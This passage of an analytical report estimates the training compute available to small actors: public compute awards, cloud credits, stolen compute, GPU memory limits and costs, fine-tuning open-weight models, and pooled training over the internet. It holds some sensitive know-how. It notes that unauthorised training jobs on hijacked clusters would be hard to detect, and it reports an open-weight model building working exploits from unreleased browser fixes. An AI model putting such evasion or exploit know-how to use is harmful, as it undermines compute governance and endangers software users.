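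Large awards are scarce. *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that Sovereign AI received more than 200 applications, for a total of over 67 million GPU-hours, within three months of opening its compute offer. Isambard-AI, Britain's largest public machine, would supply only 48 million GPU-hours if all its GPUs ran without a break for a year. Sovereign AI doubled its offer, which Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups* had valued at about £20 million a year. The new total would be worth roughly $53 million a year, while the requests would cost about $184 million at the lower October price. Applicants probably ask for more when the compute is free, so this gap exaggerates the shortage.

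Other large calls have been just as crowded. The British open access call had 8 million GPU-hours, enough for only five projects of the maximum size. Applicants had to review one another's proposals, and the rules allowed a partial lottery among the good ones. LUMI's *AI Grand Challenge winners* reports that an earlier EU contest drew 94 proposals and that four start-ups shared 8 million hours. CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced* reports that a fifth company later received 800,000 hours. In the United States, Sourwine, a writer for the Center for Digital Education, reported that a GPU shortage limited both experienced NAIRR users and beginners.

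Recipients of free compute may also have to spend their own money. Under the open access call, compute could make up at most 70% of a small firm's project costs for industrial research, and the firm had to pay the rest. If the government valued 1.4 million GPU-hours at $2.74 each, the firm would have to spend at least $1.6 million on staff, software and other costs.

Applicants also have to identify themselves and describe their work. The British open access call required a list of everyone who would use the machine. NAIRR requires all users to belong to US-based institutions, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. EuroHPC users submit a report when their allocation ends. A group that wanted to keep a training run secret would be better off renting compute commercially, even from a provider that checks its customers.

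A few awards provide more compute than $10 million could rent. In June 2026 the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages. The AI Track's *EU Selects EUROPA Consortium to Build Open Frontier AI Model* reports that the model will have more than 400 billion parameters and that the consortium will get up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing. If that share lasts a year and covers both existing and planned GPUs, it comes to about 12.6 million GPU-hours, or at most 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Indian government announced in April 2025 that the start-up Sarvam would get about 4,000 GPUs for six months. If these were H100s running continuously, they would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

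Both totals exceed the legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, although training Grok 4 took at least twenty times as much. A government can therefore raise a company's compute above the range of small actors, but only if it has examined and selected that company.

### The case for public compute and the main objection

Nagar and Eaves base their case on the economics of public goods. Anyone can use a published scientific result without leaving less for others, so its producers cannot charge everyone who benefits, and firms have little reason to pay for such research. As more of this research requires GPUs, universities and non-profits cannot afford enough of them without outside support.

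This argument is weaker for start-ups, which sell what they make and can raise money from investors. Governments support start-ups mainly to build a domestic AI industry. Davies and Vipra warn that this public money can end up with the companies that already dominate the market, because they sell the chips and cloud services it buys.

Critics of public compute mainly object that governments spend large sums on hardware that ages quickly and leaves its users far behind the leading companies. Finland's next machine, LUMI-AI, will cost €387.8 million and provide ten times the AI capacity of the current one, according to ITPro's *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*. The compute used to train frontier language models has recently grown tenfold about every 17 months. Britain plans to expand AIRR at least twentyfold between 2025 and 2030, or about 1.8-fold a year,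 while the world's AI computing power has recently grown 2.6-fold a year.

The absolute gap is also large. The four programmes in the first table have roughly 107,000 GPUs in total, including EuroHPC's planned GPUs but excluding Zenith. Even if all of them were as fast as an H100, which many are not, their combined computing power would be about 7% of the Colossus 2 data centre's. The EU plans up to seven much larger "gigafactories" with up to €10 billion of public money. However, Playtech's *Gigafabricile AI ale Europei* (2026) reports that bids for the largest are not due until December 2026 and that construction will take about 18 months after selection.

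Ageing is the weaker part of the objection. Companies still pay well for six-year-old A100s, so an old public machine can remain useful. A biology laboratory that needs 20,000 GPU-hours is no worse off if xAI has a thousand times more. But the gap matters to a government that wants to compete with the leading developers, or that wants independent researchers to study models as large as theirs.

### Credits from cloud companies

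Cloud companies offer start-ups free credit, hoping they will stay as paying customers. In 2025 Google advertised up to $350,000 over two years for AI start-ups with investors, and Amazon advertised up to $100,000 through its Activate programme. At the median advertised price of an H100-hour, $350,000 buys about 99,000 GPU-hours, or 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The actual amount depends on the provider's own prices and whether it has GPUs to rent.

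A start-up can hold credits from several cloud companies at once. These credits help with experiments and fine-tuning, which can run separately on each cloud. They help much less with one large training run, because the links between machines in different clouds would be slow.

In a public version of the same idea, the British government's *Cloud access call* offered small and medium-sized firms up to £400,000 each in credits at commercial clouds. That is about $530,000, enough for 2.1 to 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP at the October prices. The government accepted applications for only one week in July 2026 and planned to choose about 20 projects, with a ballot if too many firms applied.

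### Stolen compute

Court cases and reports by security companies give some idea of how much compute criminals have taken. In April 2024 the US Department of Justice announced that it had charged Charles O. Parks III with defrauding two cloud providers of more than $3.5 million worth of computing between January and August 2021. He used it to mine cryptocurrency worth nearly $1 million. Parks pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024 and agreed to forfeit $500,000. In August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

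The scheme earned less than 30 cents of cryptocurrency for each dollar of computing, so it could be profitable only because Parks did not pay for the computing. At the October 2026 prices, $3.5 million would buy 1.4 to 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as the largest British awards. The theft gave Parks far less capability than that because hardware in 2021 did far less work per dollar. The size of the unpaid bill also doesn't show whether the machines could have trained one model together.

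Hijacked AI clusters are closer to what a training run would need. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported a campaign, which it called ShadowRay, against clusters running Ray, a free program for spreading AI work across many machines. Over about seven months the attacks had reached hundreds of clusters, many of them with GPUs, and the attackers used them to mine cryptocurrency. Oligo estimated that the machines and computing at risk were worth almost $1 billion, but the attackers probably used only a small fraction of that. Oligo did not identify the attackers. In November 2025 it reported a second campaign against the same software, again mainly for mining. The code-hosting site GitLab removed an account that the attackers relied on, but they were active again within days.

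These are only the cases that were detected, and some kinds of theft are probably easier to detect than others. An unpaid bill of $3.5 million is hard to miss, and mining software is out of place on an AI cluster, but an unauthorised training job would look more like the cluster's normal work. The lack of known cases in which thieves trained a large model is therefore only weak evidence that none exist.

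There are better reasons to think such thefts are rare. Each guess in mining is independent, so a thief who loses a machine keeps what it has earned and can continue mining on the others. A large training run needs many linked GPUs at once, often for weeks, and stops when the owner shuts them down. A thief could save the model's progress elsewhere, but would then need another cluster of similar size to continue. A fine-tuning job of a few H100-hours could finish before the owner saw a bill, but at $2.74 per H100-hour, few people would need to steal the compute.

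## Evidence from experiments: what a few GPUs can train

Renting GPUs for six H100-hours of fine-tuning costs about $20. The model still has to fit into the memory of the GPUs that train it, and for someone with only a few cards, memory is often a tighter limit than money or time.

### What training keeps in memory

Most training today uses mixed precision, with 16-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic and 32-bit numbers where accuracy matters. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on saving memory in large training runs, calculated how many bytes of memory mixed-precision training needs per parameter. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the same count.

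| What the GPU stores for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| The parameter, at 16 bits | 2 |
| Its gradient (the latest correction), at 16 bits | 2 |
| A more precise copy of the parameter, at 32 bits | 4 |
| Two running averages of past gradients, at 32 bits each | 8 |
| Total | 16 |

The running averages belong to Adam, the most popular method for turning gradients into updates. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs

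7 × 10⁹ parameters × 16 bytes = 112 GB,

which is more than the 80 GB of an H100. Activations, the intermediate results that the backward step reuses, take up further memory, and the amount depends on how much text the GPU processes at once. *ZeRO* gives the example of GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI with 1.5 billion parameters. Its parameters fill only 3 GB, but a GPU with 32 GB could not train it with the standard software of the time.

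Standard training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a single 24 GB gaming card can train a model of at most 1.5 billion parameters, and a single H100 can train one of at most 5 billion.

### Ways to need less memory

Sharding divides the stored data among several GPUs instead of giving each a full copy. If N GPUs share everything except the 16-bit parameters, each holds 2 + 14/N bytes per parameter. With many GPUs, the saving approaches the eightfold maximum given in *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022), and the GPUs exchange no more data than in ordinary parallel training. Sharding the parameters as well reduces storage to 16/N bytes per parameter, but the GPUs must then fetch missing parameters from one another in both the forward and backward steps. This increases traffic by half, according to the formulas in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning*. For a 7-billion-parameter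 model on eight GPUs, each GPU sends about 37 GB per update instead of 25. Sending 37 GB takes a fraction of a second inside a data-centre server, but more than a second through the PCIe slots of a machine with RTX 3090s.

Offloading moves data from the GPU to the computer's ordinary memory. *Systems for Parallel and Distributed Large-Model Deep Learning Training* (2023) describes a version in which the 32-bit copy and the averages stay in ordinary memory, and the main processor calculates the updates while the GPU continues its own work. Later versions also use solid-state drives. The connection between the GPU and ordinary memory is slow, so the GPU may spend much of its time waiting.

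*Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports that mixed precision almost halves memory use without making the model less accurate. That saving has to come from the activations, because mixed precision still takes 16 bytes per parameter, the same as training entirely in 32-bit numbers (4 + 4 + 8). Storing Adam's two averages at 8 bits each reduces the total to 10 bytes, usually with little loss of quality. Developers can also save memory by discarding most activations and computing them again when needed. Discarding nearly all of them adds one more forward step, or about a third more arithmetic.

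The largest saving is available only for fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the existing model and trains a small addition to it. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters (16.8 million entries), LoRA learns two narrow tables of 4,096 by 16 and adds their product to the frozen one. The narrow tables have about 131,000 entries in total, less than 1% of the original number. Only these entries need gradients and averages, so the frozen model can be stored in memory at 4 bits per parameter.

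Tim Dettmers and colleagues introduced this 4-bit version in *QLoRA* (2023). They used it to fine-tune a model with 65 billion parameters on one 48 GB card, and the method matched ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning in their tests. But in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Dan Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA usually fell short of full fine-tuning when they taught a model programming and mathematics from large amounts of data.

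| Method for a 7-billion-parameter model | GPU memory, before activations | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard mixed precision | 112 GB | – |
| Adam's averages at 8 bits | 70 GB | some risk to quality |
| Offloading the 32-bit data | up to 28 GB | slow transfers, 84 GB of ordinary memory |
| Sharding all but the parameters over 8 GPUs | 26 GB each | needs eight GPUs |
| Sharding everything over 8 GPUs | 14 GB each | eight GPUs and 50% more traffic |
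| LoRA on a 4-bit model | about 4 GB | fine-tuning only, may learn less |

In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) estimated how long training takes with some of these methods. They timed a few training steps in each of nearly 3,000 set-ups and extrapolated to a full run. Training Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, from scratch would take 370 days on one RTX 3090 and 109 days on two. The second card more than tripled the speed, probably because the model takes up 16 GB of memory during training, which left too little room on a single 24 GB card to work efficiently.

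Every memory-saving method slowed training of the Pythia models on a single GPU. On several GPUs, the best combination of methods could cut training time by up to 71%, because the freed memory let each GPU process more text at once. The Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters would not train on any single GPU tested, even an H100 with offloading.

### The price of a card in late 2026

A shortage of memory chips has made large-memory cards much more expensive. According to The New Indian Express, manufacturers are concentrating on specialised memory for AI servers, and the research firm TrendForce expects supplies to stay tight through 2027. Ordinary computer memory is also scarce, so offloading to it is no longer a cheap substitute for these cards.

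| Card | Memory | Launch price | Price in 2026 | Largest model at 16 bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 Ti (consumer) | 16 GB | $749 | from $1,400 | 1 billion |
| RTX 5080 (consumer) | 16 GB | about $1,000 | about $2,000 | 1 billion |
| RTX 5090 (consumer) | 32 GB | about $2,000 | $4,982 for one Asus model | 2 billion |
| RTX PRO 6000 (workstation) | 96 GB | about $8,565 | $16,000 | 6 billion |

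The 2026 prices of the two cheaper cards come from TechRadar's *Nvidia GPU price hike rumor*, published in November. The RTX 5090 price comes from The Next Web, which reported that Asus had refused to supply the card at $4,429 and that the buyer's order fell through. The RTX 5090 price may be out of date, because TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics card prices had risen 35% in three months, and TechRadar describes the RTX 5090 as having almost vanished from shops.

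Nvidia raised the price of the RTX PRO 6000 in steps, to $13,250 by June (Liu, 2026, *Nvidia raises RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell GPU pricing to $13,250*) and $16,000 in August. When the card launched in March 2025, an individual with $10,000 could buy one and fine-tune fairly large models at home. The same budget now buys at most two RTX 5090s, with nothing left for the rest of the computer.

Used data-centre cards are harder to price, because they mostly change hands in private sales and one-off listings. Khandelwal and colleagues put an 80 GB A100 at $19,000 in 2024. A used one should cost less, but the rent it can earn limits how far an owner would drop the price. Even the 40 GB version brings in about $7,000 a year before costs if customers rent it continuously at the typical marketplace rate of $0.80 an hour. Many of these cards fit only special server boards or depend on a server's fans for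 cooling, so a buyer may need to buy a whole server.

### When buying is cheaper than renting

A buyer pays once for the card and then only for electricity and upkeep. Ignoring upkeep and resale value, the point at which the purchase pays for itself is

break-even hours = purchase price ÷ (hourly rent − hourly cost of electricity).

The next table assumes that electricity costs $0.15 per kilowatt-hour and that an RTX 5090 draws 0.7 kilowatts and an H100 draws 1.3, including a share of the power used by the rest of the machine. The H100's price is its $34,000 release price plus 30% for the server, roughly the markup implied by the 2024 prices in *$100K or 100 Days*.

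| Purchase | Hourly rent | Break-even, in constant use | Break-even, in use a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 at $2,500 (2025) | $0.67 | 6 months | 2 years |
| RTX 5090 at $4,982 (2026) | $0.67 | 12 months | 4 years |
| H100 at $44,000 | $2.74 to $3.53 | 18 to 24 months | 6 to 8 years |

Buying therefore suits a laboratory that keeps its machines busy day and night, while renting makes more sense for a hobbyist who trains models at weekends. Khandelwal and colleagues made a similar comparison for a machine with eight A100s. Owning it cost less than $200,000, and reserving one on AWS for five years cost about $650,000, so buying would pay for itself in about 18 months.

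Rents may keep rising, which would favour people who already own cards. The Indian cloud company CloudPe told The New Indian Express that it expected GPU cloud prices in India to rise by 15% to 20% over the following 12 to 18 months. But if the memory shortage ends, a card bought at the 2026 price will be worth far less. Owners can also start a job when every rental provider has sold out, an advantage that the table leaves out.

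### Training from scratch

In April 2024 Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions. Most could use between one and eight GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Only 17% reported pre-training models, all of them with fewer than a billion parameters. The sample was small and recruited through social media and academic chat groups, so it may not represent the field.

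Their benchmark suggests that such researchers could have done more. The original developers of Pythia-1B used 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. With well-chosen settings, four A100s could train it in 18 days, or 72 GPU-days. With default settings, the same four GPUs would have needed 41 days.

| Hardware | Pythia-1B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 RTX 3090s | 30 days | 1,250 days |
| 8 A100s (80 GB) | 9 days | 77 days |
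| 8 H100s | 4 days | 32 days |

The paper's title refers to a choice between buying four H100s for $130,000, which could train Pythia-1B in eight days, and buying two RTX 3090s for $4,000, which would take 108 days. Renting avoids this choice, because the same job takes 768 H100-hours, which cost about $3,100 at Lambda's October 2026 price for an eight-GPU machine. Training the 6.9-billion-parameter model would cost about $24,500, too much for an individual but well within a research group's budget. These figures are estimates based on a few timed steps on random data, and a full run could fail or need restarting.

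A later project did train complete models. OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy wrote nanochat, a free program that trains a small chatbot from scratch on one machine with eight H100s. Its users compete to match GPT-2's score on CORE, which combines 22 tests, in the least training time. OpenAI's original GPT-2 training run in 2019 took 168 hours on 32 of Google's AI chips and cost about $43,000. In January 2026, Karpathy spent 3.04 hours and about $73 training a model that scored slightly higher than GPT-2, according to a post of his quoted by Willison (2026).

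By 14 March the record was 1.65 hours, according to RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects. The gains came partly from 8-bit arithmetic and a better dataset. At the $3 per GPU-hour Karpathy assumed, this run cost about $40. Apidog, a software company, gives $48, but that is the price of two hours at the same rate. At the two October prices, the run would cost $36 to $47.

These figures cover only the successful run, not the many attempts Karpathy and other contributors made to find the recipe. The resulting model is also very weak by current standards. Mintlify, which hosts documentation for the project, compares it to a "kindergartener". Still, nanochat shows how fast the price of a fixed capability can fall, since the cost of matching GPT-2 dropped about a thousandfold in seven years through better methods as well as better chips.

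DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is at the upper end of the small-actor range. DeepSeek reported that the final run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that came to $5.6 million. The same number of H100-hours would cost $7.6 million to $9.8 million at the October 2026 prices, just within the budget of the richest small actor.

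DeepSeek stated that the $5.6 million left out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data, though many commentators took it as the cost of creating the model. The figure also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the hardware. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 GPUs, which would cost about $70 million at the H100's release price. A newcomer with $10 million could perhaps pay for the final run, but not for the research DeepSeek used to work out how to do it.

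### Starting from an open-weight model

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025. Renting that much compute would cost between $9.4 million and $12.3 million at the October prices, not counting any experiments. Few small actors have a reason to repeat the training run, since they can download the model. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up about 60 GB, so a single RTX PRO 6000 can run it.

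One of the cheapest successful additions to such a model is s1-32B, which Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues at Stanford and other institutions produced in early 2025. They started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Alibaba, and wanted it to reason through hard problems step by step. From about 59,000 questions they selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well written. A Google model supplied the worked answers, and the team fine-tuned the Qwen model on them for 26 minutes on 16 H100s:

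16 GPUs × 26/60 hours ≈ 7 H100-hours, or $19 to $24 at the October prices.

In Epoch AI's data, fine-tuning raised the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 47% for the original Qwen model to 59.6% for s1-32B and 63.6% for a second version trained on answers from a DeepSeek model. One benchmark is a narrow basis for judging a model. The fine-tuning was also cheap because others had paid to develop the models it relied on. Alibaba reported training the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, which for a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 350,000 times the compute of the fine-tuning run. The worked answers used for fine-tuning also came from a model that the team could not have built.

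Much larger fine-tuning runs are possible on a rented cluster. In November 2025, Prime Intellect, the start-up behind INTELLECT-1, released INTELLECT-3, a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air-Base. This open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion for each token. Prime Intellect fine-tuned it on example answers and then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other tasks that software could check.

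The technical report *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes an asynchronous system in which some GPUs generate attempts while others update the model. The GPUs that generate attempts load the new parameters without stopping, so neither group waits long for the other. Prime Intellect also built isolated environments in which the model's programs could run safely. The cost of the GPUs therefore excludes a good deal of engineering that this small company had to do.

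The project used up to 512 H200s over about two months. If all of them ran throughout, that is 737,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $3.4 million to $4.0 million at late-2026 prices and would have cost less when the run took place. Prime Intellect reported that its model scored 90.8% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 84.6% for the version that Z.ai fine-tuned itself. The company ran this comparison on its own model, but the result suggests that a funded start-up can improve a strong open-weight model in areas where a program can check the answers.

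### How far open-weight models lag behind

A small actor that starts from an open-weight model is limited by how good the best one is. Epoch AI uses its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, to measure how long open-weight models take to reach the level of the best closed ones. In October 2025 it found an average lag of three months. In May 2026 it found that the lag since January had averaged four months, or 8 ECI points, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

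The lag depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, and found a lag of four months on short cyber tasks and seven on longer ones, down from the six to ten months it had measured earlier.

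A model that lags by only a few months can still be much less capable. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) noted that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, matching a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model of the time scored 60. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber operations than the strongest closed American models, although it was probably the best open-weight model at release.

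Benchmarks may also make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, and public questions can end up in its training data. But a model well behind the frontier can still do something dangerous, even without further training. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks for about $1,000 each.

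The best open-weight models are too large for a home computer, so Epoch AI made a separate estimate for those that fit on one consumer GPU. In August 2025 it found that an RTX 5090 could run models as good as the best models from six to twelve months earlier. For example, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from July 2025 scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 in December 2024. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

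That estimate is more than a year old and assumed a card costing less than $2,500. It also applies only to running a model, not to training one. At 4 bits per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB, so it fits easily on an RTX 5090. The same card can fine-tune the model with LoRA if the training texts are short. Training all its parameters by the standard method takes 512 GB, the memory of sixteen such cards, plus more for activations.

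## Evidence from pooled training runs over the internet

What a pooled network can train depends on how many machines join and how well they work together over ordinary internet connections. Start-ups have organised several pooled training runs since 2024, and nearly all the evidence comes from their own reports.

### Why ordinary training fails over home connections

In the simplest form of parallel training, every machine holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of a batch of text. The machines then exchange gradients, and none of them can start the next batch until the exchange is complete. Epoch AI's estimate of eight days per exchange, for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on home connections, comes from

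2 × 671 × 10⁹ parameters × 32 bits ÷ (60 × 10⁶ bits per second) ≈ 8 days,

where the 2 covers sending and receiving. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. In batches of 63 million, that makes about 235,000 exchanges, which would take roughly 5,000 years. Adding machines would not help, because each one would still have to exchange a full set of gradients. To keep an exchange under ten minutes, the model could have no more than about 600 million parameters.

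### Training alone between exchanges

DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, makes exchanges much rarer. Each round has four steps:

1. Every machine starts with the same shared model.
2. Each machine trains its copy on its own text for a fixed number of steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each machine subtracts its new parameters from the shared ones. The difference sums up what it learned in the round.
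4. The machines average their differences, use the average to update the shared model, and begin the next round from there.

Suppose one parameter of the shared model is 0.50 and three machines end the round with 0.44, 0.47 and 0.41. The differences from 0.50 are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.09, and their average is 0.06. Subtracting that average from 0.50 gives 0.44, which is also the average of the three local values. DiLoCo adds momentum to this last step, so earlier rounds still influence the direction of the update.

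The copies diverge while they train separately, so the result differs slightly from that of ordinary training. According to Epoch AI, the DiLoCo researchers could still use up to 500 local steps with only a small loss of quality. That cuts the traffic 500-fold, which reduces the 5,000 years to ten.

### Sending less in each exchange

Developers also compress the differences. They can use fewer bits for each number, send only the largest changes, or do both. INTELLECT-1 used 8 bits instead of 32, and later methods use 4 or 2.

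Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run that did both. Each machine divided its differences into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block. Each of these took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block, so the saving was

(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146-fold.

Discarding 98% of the changes would normally damage the model. Error feedback limits this damage by having each machine keep what it did not send and add it to its difference in the next round. If a parameter moves slightly in the same direction every round, its changes eventually add up to enough to be sent. In this run the machines also shrank the stored remainder by 5% each round, so that old changes faded.

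By arithmetic alone, 500 local steps and 146-fold compression would cut the 5,000 years to about 25 days. But Epoch AI cautions that developers have not tested many of these methods at scale or in combination, and the Covenant run used only 30 local steps.

### Splitting the model between machines

DiLoCo requires every participant to hold the whole model, which is a drawback for people with gaming cards. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a 72-billion-parameter model takes about 1,150 GB of memory. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of recent pooled methods in *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs*. In their alternative, different machines train different sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token.

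Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layers instead. One machine holds the first few layers, another the next few, and so on. The machines pass activations forward and gradients back. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe a model they trained for the start-up Pluralis. A model like theirs produces 5,120 numbers per token at every boundary between machines, or 671 megabits for a text of 4,096 tokens. Sending that much data at 200 megabits per second takes more than three seconds.

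Pluralis reduces this transfer a hundredfold by letting each layer's output vary in only about 50 directions instead of 5,120. A machine then sends only about 50 numbers per token. The next machine already has the fixed part of the signal and uses these numbers to rebuild the rest exactly. The transfer takes a few hundredths of a second.

Slow links matter less for larger models in this arrangement. Doubling a model's width doubles the data that crosses each boundary but quadruples the computation on either side, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting.

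A more radical approach gives each block of layers its own training goal, so that blocks do not have to exchange gradients. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) nearly matched the accuracy of ordinary training this way, but with very small models and mostly on a single machine.

### Reinforcement learning

Slow connections hinder reinforcement learning less than they hinder pre-training. Most of the work is generating attempts at problems, which each machine can do alone, and a finished attempt is only text. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* reports that generating attempts often takes more than 90% of the training time. In that project, scattered Macs generated the attempts and a data-centre GPU calculated the model updates.

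Most of the data goes to the machines that write attempts, because they need the updated parameters. A 32-billion-parameter model at 16 bits is 64 GB, which takes about 43 minutes to download at 200 megabits per second. Developers therefore let these machines use a version of the model that is a few updates old. Prime Intellect did this in INTELLECT-2 (2025), which used more than 800 machines to improve a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model. The machines writing attempts used four times as much compute as those doing the training.

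Further training on examples also works over the internet, according to one developer. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that a version of the model trained on 24 machines or clusters in the company's Psyche network scored higher than a version trained centrally. In all these cases, the contributors started from a model that someone else had pre-trained.

### INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B

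Pre-training from scratch is a harder test of pooled training. In 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 with DiLoCo on up to 112 H100s, pooled from participants it had chosen in five countries on three continents. The machines trained independently for about 38 minutes at a time, then took one to seven minutes to exchange results. They spent 83% of the time computing in the worldwide set-up, compared with 96% when all of them were in the United States.

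Covenant-72B, which the company Covenant AI presented in March 2026, had 72 billion parameters and was open to anyone with suitable hardware. The contributors trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens:

6 × 72 × 10⁹ × 1.1 × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP,

or eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. Lidin and colleagues called it the largest pooled pre-training run to date. At most 20 participants, or "peers", contributed to any one update, 16.9 on average, and at least 70 contributed at some point.

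"Anyone with suitable hardware" is a small group, since each peer was expected to have at least eight B200s. Renting a machine with eight B200s from Lambda costs about $1,300 a day, so an individual with $10,000 could take part for a week. The run showed that strangers can train a model together on data-centre hardware, but not whether they could do so on home computers.

After every 20 minutes of training, the peers spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging results, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with the connection speeds Lidin and colleagues give, which are 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. One peer's compressed update is about 16 gigabits, which would take 143 seconds to upload, and downloading the updates of 19 other peers would take about ten minutes. At those speeds, the peers would have been computing at most two-thirds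 of the time. Perhaps the stated speeds applied to each GPU rather than each peer, or the real connections were faster.

The finished model, Covenant-72B, scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects on which guessing gives 25%. INTELLECT-1 scored only 32.7%, so this is a big step forward for pooled training. Meta's Llama-2-70B scored 65.6% in the same evaluation, although Meta had trained it on nearly twice as many tokens. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Covenant AI could use better training data than Meta had then. Covenant-72B scored lower than Llama-2-70B on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, two tests of common sense. In *ImportAI 449*, an issue of his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes Covenant-72B as a model that people would have enjoyed using in 2023 or 2024 but "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

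### Checking and paying contributors

An open run needs a way to detect people who submit useless or copied work. Covenant-72B used a program called Gauntlet, which measured how well the model predicted a small sample of text before and after applying a peer's update, and raised the peer's score if the predictions improved. Gauntlet also compared the improvement on text assigned to that peer with that on other text. A peer whose update helped more with the other text had probably not done its own work, so it received a negative score. The system also scaled down unusually large updates so that no single peer could dominate the average.

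Peers earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network with its own cryptocurrency, TAO. The organisers kept more peers active than they needed so that others could replace any that dropped out. An average of 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round, and about 30% of these updates went unused.

Such payments depend on the price of the token and on whoever controls the network. In April 2026, a month after presenting the model, Covenant AI left Bittensor. It accused the network's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of suspending payments to its part of the network, and The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that TAO fell 15%. Steeves replied that he had no power to suspend payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). A 15% fall in TAO cuts the value of contributors' payments by 15%, while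 their electricity and rental bills stay the same.

Bittensor's users continued training models without Covenant AI, on a much smaller scale. TAO Daily's *128 Strangers, 5 Minutes, 5 TAO, One Model* describes a run that began in June 2026 and aimed to train a 3-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens. That takes 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/500 of the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

### Pluralis and smaller GPUs

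Pluralis comes closer to training on ordinary people's machines. It trained its 8.6-billion-parameter model, Pluralis-8B, on 500 billion tokens over 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June 2026. Contributors needed a GPU with at least 24 GB of memory, and Pluralis admitted only consumer cards, workstation cards and one data-centre card, the L40S. RTX 4090s and 5090s made up 55% of the 330 contributed machines, and L40S cards made up 22%. By the end of the run, the L40S was the most common card in the network.

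The pipeline had seven stages, and several machines held copies of each. Software sent each piece of text through one machine per stage, giving faster machines more work and skipping any that had failed. Every 20 steps, the machines in a stage averaged a different 5% of their parameters in the background, so a complete pass took 400 steps. A machine that had just joined received averages before contributing to them, because its outdated parameters would have undone some of the others' training. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and training recovered even when many left at once.

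The contributors were not typical households, though. Each machine needed at least 80 GB of RAM, more than most gaming computers have, and the median machine had 504 GB, which suggests that many were servers. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* confirms that its runs include machines rented from cloud companies and GPU marketplaces as well as GPUs at home.

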